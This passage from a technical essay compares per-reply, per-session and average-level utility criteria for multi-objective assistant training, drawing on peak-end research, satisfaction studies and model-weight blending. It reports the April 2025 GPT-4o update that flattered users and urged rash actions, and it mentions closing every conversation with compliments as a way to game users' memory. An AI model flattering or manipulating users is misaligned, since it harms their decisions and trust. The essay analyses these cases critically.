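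The developer can then repeat the comparison with replies further apart in time to find out whether compensation stops at the end of a conversation, as the session criterion assumes, or can happen over any period. A user whose utility is linear in each reply would also be indifferent, but the criteria agree for that user.

Compensation is plausible when the user draws on a common pool, such as money, time or the information gathered in a conversation, but less plausible when the user acts on each reply separately. Mertens and colleagues use car collisions as a physical example of the second case. The risk of injury rises more than proportionally with the force of the impact, so many gentle bumps are less dangerous than one violent crash with the same total force. To estimate the total risk, we should therefore add up the risks from each collision rather than the forces.

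### How session length changes the result

If compensation works only within a session, the length of the session determines how much variation costs the user. For a single attribute with mean m and variance v, the average of n independent replies has variance v/n. The rule that the gap is about half the variance times the curvature then becomes

E[u(r̄)] ≈ u(m) + ½u″(m) × v/n,

where u″ is the second derivative, which is negative for a concave function. Ten replies per session therefore reduce the penalty for variation to about a tenth.

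The table applies this to the running example, with figures calculated from the definitions and the made-up scores. The approximation adds the penalties for the two attributes.

| Replies per session | Coin toss at every reply, exact | Coin toss at every reply, approximate | Strict alternation | Always balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.90 | 3.22 | 2.77 |
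| 3 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.15 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.22 | 2.77 |

The coin toss overtakes the balanced assistant at three replies, but the approximation gives two because it underestimates how steeply the logarithm falls near 1. The approximation becomes accurate once the session averages cluster around 5. Developers should therefore calculate the exact value when sessions are short and replies vary widely.

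Mertens and colleagues describe a similar intermediate case, in which workers are exposed to a toxic substance. Toxicologists also study exposure over about 90 days, roughly three of the paper's monthly schedules. Mertens and colleagues suggest applying utility to the total dose from three schedules, which would vary less, relative to its size, than the dose from one.

If every pair of replies in a session has correlation ρ, the variance of the session average is v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This equals v/n when the replies are uncorrelated. If ρ is 1, the variance stays at v however long the session is, which is why an assistant that tosses the coin once per session stays at 2.20. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the variance never falls below ρv. If ρ is 0.2, even an endless session reduces the penalty no further than five independent replies would.

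Replies within a session seem likely to be correlated in practice, because a language model writes each reply with the conversation so far in its input, and a terse first reply may make a terse second one more likely. Suppose the assistant keeps one expert for the whole session in a fraction ρ of sessions and picks an expert by coin toss for each reply in the rest, so that the correlation between replies is ρ. With three replies per session, the mix does better than the balanced assistant only if ρ is below about 0.19. With ten replies, the limit is about 0.39. Above about 0.44, the mix does worse however long the session is. A developer who relies on compensation within sessions therefore has to measure how much replies vary within each session as well as across all of them.

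### Why the assistant needs to remember

Strict alternation does better than the coin because the second reply makes up for what the first one lacked. After two replies the average is (5, 5), worth log 25. An assistant that draws each reply independently reaches this average only by chance, so an assistant that reaches it every time has to keep track of its earlier replies.

Kim, Suh and colleagues show how past replies can change the best next one. They return to the choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), but suppose the agent has already earned (2, 0). The possible totals are then (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), worth log 11, log 24 and log 27, so the best choice is now (1, 9) instead of (4, 4). Likewise, a user who has already received mostly brief replies gains more from an exhaustive reply than from a balanced one.

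The same thing happened in their taxi simulation. Halfway through one shift, the taxi had served the first group of passengers three times. The ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued with the first.

The average-level criterion removes the need to make up for past replies within a session, but it creates a different difficulty, because the agent has to consider cases other than the one it is in. Ding and colleagues study a game called Space Traders, in which a ship makes a two-leg trip and must succeed at least 88% of the time while travelling as fast as possible. On either leg, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time and a slower route always succeeds. After a successful first leg by the direct route, an agent that looks only at the rest of the trip would take the direct route again, since 90% is above the requirement. But two direct legs succeed only 81%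 of the time. The best policy is to take the slow route on the second leg, to allow for other trips that failed on the first.

Training an assistant to remember also requires more varied data. Kim, Suh and colleagues learn policies from recorded episodes, and their method assumes that the records cover each situation with different amounts of reward already accumulated. Training an assistant this way would require recorded conversations in which users ask similar questions after very different earlier replies. The researchers suggest starting some recorded episodes with a nonzero accumulated reward, which only partly solves the problem.

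Balancing one reply against another is also open to objection. An alternating assistant might answer a question about a train time with three pages because its last reply was short, and then answer a tax question in six words. These replies score highly because the calculation gives every message equal weight and applies the same utility function to each. A developer could give more weight to important messages or score thoroughness relative to what the user asked. Both changes would help, but the more closely the scores depend on the message, the less one reply can make up for another.

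### Which attributes compensate

The same attribute can pass the test in one situation and fail it in another. The following cases are judgements about what a typical user would accept, not measurements.

Reading time comes closest to adding up across replies in general. For someone who reads twenty replies a day, a minute saved on one offsets an extra minute on another, and the same is true of money spent on tokens. But a traveller with two minutes to change trains gets no help from yesterday's short replies. Mertens and colleagues point out a similar mixture in business, where average time per order determines a company's costs but a few very long waits can lead to bad reviews. The most serious doubt about adding up reading time is that small savings may be useless, since sixty replies that each save one second don't give the user a free minute. If only noticeable savings count, utility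 depends on the single reply.

A funny reply can make up for a dry one to some extent, because a user who enjoys a joke now and then doesn't need one in every reply. However, ten jokes in one reply and none in the next nine are worse than one joke in each. This suggests a utility function with diminishing returns to humour within each reply, summed over the conversation. One objection is that timing matters more than quantity, and that no number of serious replies makes up for a joke about a funeral. The developer could score how well the humour suits the message, but suitable jokes elsewhere wouldn't make up for the funeral joke either.

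With tone, a user often wants a particular level rather than as much as possible. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* compares two ways to measure success at hitting a target. The first is the distance from the target to the average outcome, and the second is the average distance from the target to each outcome. Suppose a user wants a formality of 5 out of 10 and the assistant alternates between 1 and 9. The first measure gives an error of 0 because the average is 5, while the second gives an error of 4 because every reply misses by 4. A user who has to forward these replies to colleagues will care about the second. In favour of the first, people may form an overall impression of an assistant's manner, and a warm reply can soften the effect of a cold one. But the average score may not describe that impression well, so how impressions form needs to be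 studied.

An accurate reply usually doesn't make up for an inaccurate one. A correct answer about Portugal's tax rules doesn't repair a wrong one about Spain's, though a later correction can if it arrives before the user has acted. The best counterexample is a user who combines many answers. Someone who adds up 500 rough estimates may not mind errors in each one, since overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

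A user can tolerate a certain error rate without correct answers making up for wrong ones. For example, a user may accept that 2% of answers are wrong because each error takes only ten minutes to check. The user loses the same ten minutes to each error, and that loss counts the same whether utility applies to each reply or to the average.

Medical answers resemble accuracy in this respect, but repeated use complicates the example of the patient. Over several years, a user may ask an assistant hundreds of health questions, and a full list of warnings about one drug doesn't make up for a missing warning about another. Within a conversation, though, a warning in the first reply may not need repeating in the third, because the user still has the information. Some medical quantities also accumulate. In radiotherapy, for example, Mertens and colleagues note that doctors spread the dose over many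 sessions to spare healthy organs, while the total has to be high enough to kill the tumour. Advice on a diet or an exercise plan can work in a similar way. So the developer has to consider the particular quantity rather than assume that the per-reply criterion applies to everything medical.

If the assistant can act as well as answer, some of its actions can't be undone. An assistant that deletes the only copy of a user's photographs can't make up for it by being careful with the next hundred folders. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about a reservoir: a policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining all the water is unacceptable, however good its other outcomes. If the photographs are backed up, the user loses only the time it takes to restore them, which can be added to other lost time.

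The main objection to judging actions one at a time is that the assistant could end up asking for confirmation before every small step. This is a fair objection to a rule that forbids all risk, but the per-reply criterion allows some risk because it counts the annoyance of each confirmation as well as the loss from each mistake, and weights both by how often they occur.

Agreement with the user is the clearest case in which an average can mislead. Suppose half of a user's business plans are sound. One assistant endorses the sound plans and criticises the others, while a second does the opposite. Both agree with the user half the time, but only the first is useful. Unfounded criticism of a good plan doesn't compensate for praise of a bad one. Encouragement in one reply can, however, compensate for bluntness in the next, since it may make the criticism easier to accept.

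There is still a case for looking at the overall rate of agreement. If an assistant agrees with everything, the user learns nothing from its approval, so each endorsement is worth more when the assistant sometimes disagrees. The value of one reply then depends on what the assistant says in others, and scoring that reply alone would miss this. But the assistant has to disagree in the right places. A developer who adjusts only the rate could reach 50% agreement with either assistant.

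## How people judge a series of replies, and what ratings of single replies miss

Whether a good reply makes up for a bad one depends partly on how people combine a series of experiences into one judgement. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly with pain, films and ordinary days. The evidence on whether people average is mixed, although summaries of this work often conclude that they don't. For an assistant, it also matters what people average when they do.

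### Peaks, endings and duration

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Their ratings were about 8.4 at 60 seconds in both trials, and fell by 2.65 on average over the extra 30 seconds.

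The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although it included all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 11 students who had felt little or no relief at the end, 6 chose the short trial, so the milder ending was probably why most students chose the long one. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

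Kahneman and colleagues explain such choices with the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and its duration counts for little. In an earlier study that they describe, people read lists of discomfort ratings taken every five minutes and judged the whole episode. They considered 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak-end rule gives (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the longer list and 8 for the shorter one. The plain average is also lower for the longer list, but only slightly, at 4.75 against 5. The sum is higher for the longer list, at 19 against 15. This pair of lists is therefore strong evidence that people don't add up the ratings, but much weaker evidence that they don't average them.

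The pattern also appears in hospitals. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded the pain of 154 patients during colonoscopy and 133 during lithotripsy, which breaks up stones in the body. The patients' later judgements of total pain correlated strongly with the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. Long procedures were not remembered as particularly bad. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short extra time at the end for half of the patients. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues review this literature in *From Experience to Memory* (2019) and report that such milder endings made the memory less negative.

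*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak and end of an experience together correlated at 0.58 with people's later judgement of it (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and its duration had practically no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted that judgement about as well as the peak and end did.

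Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008), in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, give two reasons why a person with a high peak and a high ending is likely to have a high average too. Some people feel the same stimulus more strongly than others, and an impression tends to persist from one moment to the next. So if peak and end predict memory well in a study, it doesn't follow that people ignore the rest of the experience.

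### When the average predicts better

The average predicts people's judgements best in studies of more varied experiences. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, asked 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark how they had felt during each episode of the previous day. The average of these feelings, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how they judged the day. Endings made no difference. Awful moments lowered the judgement beyond their effect on the average, and wonderful moments occasionally raised it.

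Strijbosch and colleagues found something similar with 40 students who watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes, then retold it and rated their emotions for each part. Average ratings predicted their overall memory of the film better than peaks and endings did. This small study would be weak evidence alone, but its result agrees with Miron-Shatz's, which came from far larger samples. For demanding mental work, *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) found that the average, peak and end each helped explain how much effort people remembered, while the total did not.

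Months of using an assistant resemble a series of ordinary days more than a colonoscopy, because the episodes serve different purposes, most are mild, and hours pass between them. Miron-Shatz leaves open whether the findings extend to events that form a cohesive unit, and a single conversation with one goal, such as a two-hour attempt to repair a spreadsheet, may be such a unit. The influence of peaks and endings may also fade with time. Strijbosch and colleagues cite a study of holidays in which both predicted people's memories the day after and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks.

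Miron-Shatz averaged how people felt in each episode. A feeling is closer to the output of a utility function than to its input, so this average has the form E[u(r)], which is the per-reply criterion. Its success is therefore not evidence for the average-level criterion, u(E[r]). That evidence would have to come from people who judge a period by the average amount of some attribute, such as the thoroughness of the replies. Nothing in the research on days suggests that a user who gets log 9 from every reply of the coin-tossing assistant would look back on a month of them as worth log 25. If awful moments get extra weight, as they did in these samples, variation could lower the user's judgment of the period by more than the per-reply criterion implies.

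### Turns, queries and whole sessions

Research on search engines and voice assistants is closer to this case because people judge a series of answers. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) describes a laboratory study of complex search tasks that took several queries. People's satisfaction with the session correlated most with the last query. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) similarly reports that, among the formulas researchers use to score search sessions, those that give later queries more weight correlate most strongly with users' satisfaction.

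Memory is only one possible reason. People stop searching when they have found the answer or given up, so the last query often decides whether the session succeeded. Someone who finds the right passport renewal form on the fifth try is satisfied because they have the form. The 2024 paper adds that users who are satisfied after the first few queries may not need any more. The number of replies in a session therefore depends partly on their quality, because an excellent reply can end the conversation sooner.

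The laboratory study also found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session. A middling answer may look good after three useless ones. This is a problem for the simplest per-reply criterion, in which u depends only on the scores of one reply. A developer can still apply utility to each reply, but the function has to take the earlier replies into account.

Two studies of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa relate single turns (a user request and the response) to whole dialogues. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) uses 1,042 ratings from users, who scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 when it ended. Its model predicts these ratings from features of the last turn, statistics over all turns and the average estimated satisfaction with the turns, so it can use both the ending and the average.

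*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) uses a larger dataset, with 3,129 dialogues and 20,167 turns, or about six turns per dialogue. Trained annotators rated the turns, while users rated the dialogues. A gap between turn and dialogue ratings could therefore come from the difference in raters as well as from how people combine turns into an overall judgment. In separate tests, however, the annotators' scores correlated at 0.8 or more with users' own turn ratings.

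In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), annotators rated other people's conversations, both turn by turn and as whole dialogues. The relevance of the turns explained about 57% of the variance in the overall impression, and a rating of understanding across the whole dialogue explained about 63%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they overlap. The annotators agreed only moderately on the overall impression (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

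*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that ratings of whole conversations can dilute the few turns on which a user's satisfaction depends, and that they don't show which reply was at fault. Its remedy is feedback from the original users on single turns. This helps a developer find the bad reply, but it doesn't show how the replies work together.

These results can't show which criterion is correct, because they relate satisfaction with turns to satisfaction with sessions, and users' satisfaction with a turn already reflects whatever utility function they have. The Alexa data could help if someone scored every turn for brevity and thoroughness, then checked whether users' ratings of dialogues follow the average of the turns' utilities or the utility of the turns' average scores.

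### Confident errors and later trust

Some replies change the value of later ones. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers from an AI system lowered users' trust. The loss of trust lasted over many later interactions and made the users and the system less effective together. Users also learned to trust the system less on the types of question for which it was badly calibrated.

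After a few confident errors, a correct answer about the same subject is worth less to the user, who may ignore it or spend ten minutes checking it. This is nearly the reverse of compensation. An accuracy score for each reply misses that loss, whether the developer applies u to each reply or to the average, because the later replies still score as correct. Consistent with this, the researchers predicted trust better with models that keep track of past interactions, such as recurrent neural networks.

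To include this effect, a developer could score how much a reply helped the user in practice. A correct answer would then score lower if it came after a series of confident errors. Annotators who see one reply at a time can't give such a score, because they have no history with the assistant.

### Four weeks with a steered assistant

The most direct evidence on long use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how "relationship-seeking" an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, was. A highly relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, discloses more about itself over time and shows interest in the user as a friend would. They set the level by adding a fixed direction, multiplied by λ, to the model's internal activations. Their five versions ranged from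 cold and formal (λ = −1) to very warm (λ = 1), with the unmodified model at 0.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version, a type of topic (personal or political), and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with all the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

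| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Stable |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | Benefit shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose, and rose faster for the warm versions |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference | Measured only before and after |

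The versions' immediate appeal did not match their later effects. People liked the warm versions less over time and the cool ones more. Those with a warm version also became more attached and more interested in future AI companionship, and their health did not improve. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". They found that 23% of participants wanted the model more while liking it less. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want it more. Compared with the cool versions, the warm ones produced one additional case of the worrying separation between wanting and liking for every 23 people, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal topics.

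A developer who tested the models for one day would have measured an advantage in engagement nearly three times as large as the one users still felt on the twentieth day. This error would have come from measuring too early rather than from rating single replies, since the participants rated whole conversations.

These results are a problem for all three criteria because each applies one fixed utility function. If the user's response to warmth changes with exposure, the same score vector is worth less in week four than in week one. The average-level criterion also ignores the order of the replies, so it scores a model that starts warm and becomes businesslike the same as one that does the opposite. A developer can fix this by letting u depend on how much of the attribute the user has already had, but that requires data from many weeks.

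Engagement peaked at λ = 0.5, between the neutral version (λ = 0) and the very warm one (λ = 1). If only people's ratings of single conversations count, an assistant that tosses a coin between those two versions before each conversation must do worse than one that stays at 0.5, even though the average λ is the same. But each participant kept one version for the whole month, so the trial couldn't show whether a warm conversation on Monday makes up for a cold one on Tuesday.

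The results also call for caution because participants talked to the model at the researchers' request, and the model is much smaller than the leading ones. The comparison between a month of use and a single conversation is weaker than the rest because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. However, these limitations give little reason to trust first impressions.

### Experience, memory and what is good for the user

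"How good a reply is for the user" could mean how the user feels while reading it, how the user remembers it, or whether it leaves the user better off. The cold-water experiment shows that the first two can differ. The long trial contained more pain but left a better memory, and the students chose based on the memory. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that students would have kept a hand in the warming water after the first 60 seconds if someone had offered them a towel. The four-week trial shows that how users feel can also differ from whether they are better off, since warm models improved people's mood for a while but had no measurable effect on their health.

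If utility means momentary experience, the per-reply criterion follows almost directly, because the user experiences each reply but not the average score vector. If it means remembered experience, none of the three criteria fits well, because memory may give extra weight to the last or worst reply and may change over the weeks. If it means what is good for the user, it depends on consequences, which add up across replies for some attributes but not for others.

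Memory matters because people decide whether to go back to an assistant, or to a doctor, by what they remember, and a frightening memory of a useful procedure can keep a patient away from the next one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) treats the deliberate use of the peak-end rule in medicine as an ethical question. An assistant could do something equivalent by ending every conversation with a compliment. If the peak-end rule holds within conversations, users would remember them more fondly, but the answers would be no better. A developer who maximises remembered satisfaction has no reason to refuse this trick, which seems to me a good reason not to treat remembered satisfaction as the user's utility.

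### What comparisons of single replies can identify

Reward models learn a score v from people's choices between two replies to the same message. The predicted chance that someone prefers reply a to reply b is σ(v(a) − v(b)). We can't tell from these choices, however many we collect, whether the user's utility applies to each reply or to the average over many replies.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both have the utility function log(brevity) + log(thoroughness). Ana applies it to each reply and averages the results, while Ben averages the brevity and thoroughness scores over all replies and then applies it. The average of one reply's scores is just those scores, so Ana and Ben give the same answer to every question about single replies. For example, both prefer a balanced reply, worth log 16, to a terse one, worth log 9. But when there are two replies, Ana prefers both to be balanced, while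 Ben prefers one terse and one exhaustive.

Developers who train a model to maximise the average of v still treat every user like Ana. That may be a sensible default, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it.

If v is the logarithm of the product of the two scores, the formula predicts that people prefer the balanced reply 16/25 = 64% of the time. If v is the product itself, it predicts σ(16 − 9), or 99.9%. The frequencies can thus distinguish two functions that rank all replies in the same order. But differences in v measure how consistently people choose one reply over another, which may not match how much better that reply is for them. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply without a typing error to the same reply with one, although the error barely affects the reader. To use v in a per-reply average, a developer has to assume that people choose more consistently when the difference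 between the replies matters more to them.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which signals of this kind misled it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

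The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company's first explanation was similar, that immediate approval had too much influence and users became dissatisfied over time.

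Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment, and the update included several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons contributed. The case also isn't evidence for the average-level criterion over the per-reply one. Training for more thumbs-up is a per-reply method, since it adds up approval reply by reply, but it failed because it used approval as the measure of utility. Advice to quit a job on impulse is bad for the user even as a single reply, so a per-reply criterion with a better u would reject it.

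When an assistant praises every idea, the harm lies in the pattern, because the user learns nothing from the praise. But flattering replies that fuel anger or encourage rash decisions can do harm the first time.

### Training on whole conversations

One way to address these problems is to train on preferences between whole conversations, which researchers call multi-turn preference learning. A person compares two conversations, and the reward model learns a score, U, for each. Such data could distinguish Ana from Ben if they include conversations with similar average scores but different spreads. If all the conversations are equally steady, the two users still give the same answers.

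The form of the reward model also matters. Defining U as the sum of separate scores for each reply makes it easier to work out which reply deserves the credit. But for conversations of the same length, it also builds in the per-reply criterion, so the model can't learn that a user is like Ben, whatever the data. A reward model that reads the whole conversation and gives it one score can learn either pattern.

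Comparing whole conversations gives less information for the same effort than comparing single replies. Comparing two ten-reply conversations produces one choice, while ten comparisons of single replies produce ten. The conversations also diverge after the first reply, because the user's next message depends on it, so the later replies no longer answer the same questions. If people judge a conversation largely by its ending, as the search studies suggest they may, a model trained on their choices could learn to produce a good last reply at the expense of the earlier ones.

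A whole conversation is still short compared with the period over which many people use an assistant. Kirk and colleagues collected a rating after each complete conversation, and the ratings from the first day were still misleading. Training on conversations can reveal how replies work together within a session, but developers need to collect ratings over weeks to capture effects that develop that slowly.

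### A choice test for one user's criterion

To find out which criterion fits a user, a developer can ask the user to make choices for which the criteria predict different answers. It helps to start with two extreme replies that the user considers equally good, such as the terse reply (9, 1) and the exhaustive reply (1, 9).

The first step is to find the balanced reply (m, m) that the user considers exactly as good as either extreme. For Ana and Ben, m is 3, because 3 × 3 = 9 × 1.

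The developer next tests for compensation by asking the user to choose between two sessions of two replies each, with equal average scores but different spreads. In the mixed session, one reply is terse and the other exhaustive. In the steady session, both replies score (5, 5). Ana prefers the steady session, while Ben is indifferent. The developer then lowers the scores of the steady replies until the user switches to the mixed session. Ben switches as soon as the scores fall below 5, and Ana only when they fall below 3.

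The last step replaces the mixed session with chance. The user sends one message a day for several weeks, so each session has one reply. Every day the assistant either gives a sure reply (m, m) or picks one of the two extremes by coin toss. The developer again looks for the m at which the user switches.

| Criterion | Switching point, mixed session | Switching point, daily coin toss |
|---|---|---|
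| Per-reply | 3 | 3 |
| Session | 5 | 3 |
| Average-level | 5 | 5 |

Since this user finds the two extremes equally good, they value the coin toss exactly as much as either extreme if their utility applies to each reply, whatever the curvature of u. A low switching point therefore shows a lack of compensation and can't result from a general dislike of risk. A user with linear utility would already have said 5 in the first step, in which case the three criteria agree and the developer can stop.

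Real answers will often fall between 3 and 5, which would mean partial compensation. We can also use them to estimate α, the parameter that Kim, Suh and colleagues use to move from ESR to SER. If each reply counts as an episode, the switching point m satisfies m^α = (9^α + 1)/2, so a user who switches at 4 has an α of 0.5. An answer above 5 in the session choice would suggest that the user likes variety, or that a terse and an exhaustive reply are more useful together than apart. An answer below 3 for the coin toss suggests that the user dislikes not knowing what to expect.

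To apply the per-reply criterion, the developer also needs to know the sizes of the differences in utility, which a second kind of gamble can measure. The user chooses once between a sure reply and an even chance of an excellent reply (9, 9) or a poor one (1, 1). A user whose utility is the product of the scores prefers the sure reply only if it scores above about 6.4 on both attributes, since 6.4² ≈ (81 + 1)/2. If utility is the logarithm of that product, the threshold is 3.

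A few precautions follow from the research on memory and long use. The terse and exhaustive replies should appear in random order, in case users give more weight to the last one they read. Users should read actual replies, not descriptions of average scores. They should also choose again after a month with the assistant they picked, since their first-day preference may not last.

The weakest part of the test is the assumption that 5 lies halfway between 1 and 9 on the scale, which is reasonable for length in tokens but doubtful for a rating of thoroughness. If the scale is distorted, a switching point of 5 no longer shows that the user cares about the average. A switching point equal to the one from the first step can be interpreted without this assumption, because it only means that the user finds the mixed session as good as two replies that are each worth either extreme. The test can therefore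 support the per-reply criterion with rough scores, but it needs a well-measured attribute to support either of the other two.

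## Blending model weights compared with switching between models

Suppose a developer already has the terse and exhaustive experts, and the user wants something in between. The developer can average the experts' parameters and use the resulting model for every reply, or keep the experts separate and pick one for each reply or each session. All three methods can target the same long-run average scores, but the user will read very different replies.

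### How weight blending works

The usual recipe comes from *Rewarded soups*, by Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023). The developer starts with one pre-trained model that already follows instructions, makes a copy for each attribute and trains each copy by reinforcement learning on that attribute's reward alone. This produces experts with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The developer then picks nonnegative coefficients λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1 and calculates

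θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

for every parameter in the network. If a parameter is 0.26 in the terse expert and 0.10 in the exhaustive one, it becomes 0.18 with equal coefficients, or 0.22 if the terse expert gets three quarters of the weight. The blended model is the same size as one expert and costs no more to run.

The developer can use the user's weights as the coefficients, or try many sets of coefficients on validation messages and keep the set with the highest reward for the user. Neither option requires further training, which was the main attraction in 2023, when the standard alternative was to train a separate model for every trade-off.

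Averaging the parameters of two networks does not obviously produce a working network, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues attribute the method's success to the experts' shared pre-trained starting point. Pre-training keeps the experts' parameters close together, and a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, so the blend's output is close to the average of the experts' outputs. This no longer holds if each network starts from random parameters.

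The output here is the model's prediction of the next token, and averaging predictions differs from averaging finished replies. Suppose that after each sentence the terse expert ends its reply with probability 0.9 and the exhaustive expert with probability 0.1. Their replies then average about 1.1 and 10 sentences, so switching between them equally often gives an average of about 5.6 sentences. A blend that averages the two predictions with equal weight ends its reply with probability 0.5 after each sentence, so its replies average 2 sentences, which is much closer to the terse expert's average than to the exhaustive expert's.

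### What switching guarantees

If the assistant picks the terse expert with probability p, its expected score vector is p times the terse expert's average plus (1 − p) times the exhaustive expert's average. As p goes from 0 to 1, this vector traces the straight line between the two averages. The argument works for any two models, even from different companies, because switching doesn't change their parameters. It assumes that the choice of expert is independent of the message. If a rule sends questions about train times to the terse expert and questions about tax returns to the exhaustive one, the average can move off the line, and a good rule should move it above the line.

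Switching can also beat a single policy that lies between two others. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) give an example in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, using the same Space Traders game as Ding and colleagues, with its required success rate of 88%. Besides the direct and slow routes, the ship can use a teleporter that is instantaneous but works only 85% of the time. The table adds the duration of a successful trip, calculated from the paper's rewards.

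| Policy | Chance of success | Average time | Time of a successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route both ways | 100% | 22 | 22 |
| Teleport out, slow route back | 85% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Direct route out, slow route back | 90% | 14.5 | 16 |
| Teleport out with probability 0.65, otherwise slow; slow route back | 90.25% | 13.225 | 10 or 22 |

Taking the direct route out and the slow route back is the best policy that makes no random choices. The policy in the last row chooses between the first two policies at the start of each trip, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65. With time counted as a negative reward, its mean is (0.9025, −13.225), which is better on both objectives than the non-random policy's (0.9, −14.5). Any teleporting probability between about 0.56 and 0.67 would also be better on both. If the mean of the first objective only has to stay above 88%, the ship can teleport on almost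 80% of trips and cut the average time to about 11.2.

A trader who must be back within 18 units of time to repay a loan should still avoid the mixture. The direct route out gets this trader back in time on 90% of trips, compared with only 55% for the mixture. Vamplew and colleagues themselves warn that policies with such widely varying outcomes may not suit every context, and that many problems call for a more consistent outcome.

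They are equally critical of the opposite choice. An agent that tries to meet the success requirement on every trip has to take the slow route both ways, which takes 22 units of time and is far worse for a trader who cares about the average. A strict requirement on each outcome can therefore describe the user as poorly as an average can.

### When a blend beats switching

Suppose a blend of the terse expert (9, 1) and the exhaustive one (1, 9) scores c on both attributes in every reply. With the logarithmic utility used so far, the blend's utility is log c² under every criterion, because its replies don't vary.

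Under the average-level criterion, switching evenly between the models has a utility of log 25, so the blend is better if c² > 25, that is, if c is above 5. Under the per-reply criterion, switching has a utility of only log 9, so the blend is better if c is above 3. If c is between 3 and 5, switching is better under the average-level criterion, but the blend is better under the per-reply criterion. The balanced assistant from earlier sections, with c = 4, is in this range.

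For the session criterion, the threshold depends on how often the assistant switches between models and how long the sessions are. Blending is better if c exceeds the threshold in the table.

| Criterion | Expert chosen for each reply | Expert chosen for each session |
|---|---|---|
| Per-reply | 3 | 3 |
| Session of two replies | 3.87 | 3 |
| Session of ten replies | 4.83 | 3 |
| Average-level | 5 | 5 |

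Changing the switching probabilities doesn't improve switching's score under the per-reply criterion, because both experts' replies are worth log 9 to this user. If utility applies to the average levels over many replies, the even mixture is already the best one.

The disagreement can also go the other way if utility is convex, for example the sum of the squared scores. Each expert's reply is then worth 82 and a blended reply is worth 2c², so the blend is better under the per-reply criterion only if c is above 6.4. Under the average-level criterion, switching evenly between the experts is worth 50, so the blend is better if c is above 5. Between 5 and 6.4, the blend is better under the average-level criterion and switching is better under the per-reply criterion. A user with this utility would do better still with one expert all the time. If utility is a weighted sum with equal weights, the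 threshold is 5 under every criterion.

### How good blends are in practice

Whether c falls between 3 and 5 in practice is an empirical question, and *Rewarded soups* addresses it indirectly. Rame and colleagues base their method on a working hypothesis: for each reward, the blend scores at least as high as the weighted average of the experts' scores. In symbols,

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + λ₂Rₖ(θ₂) + …

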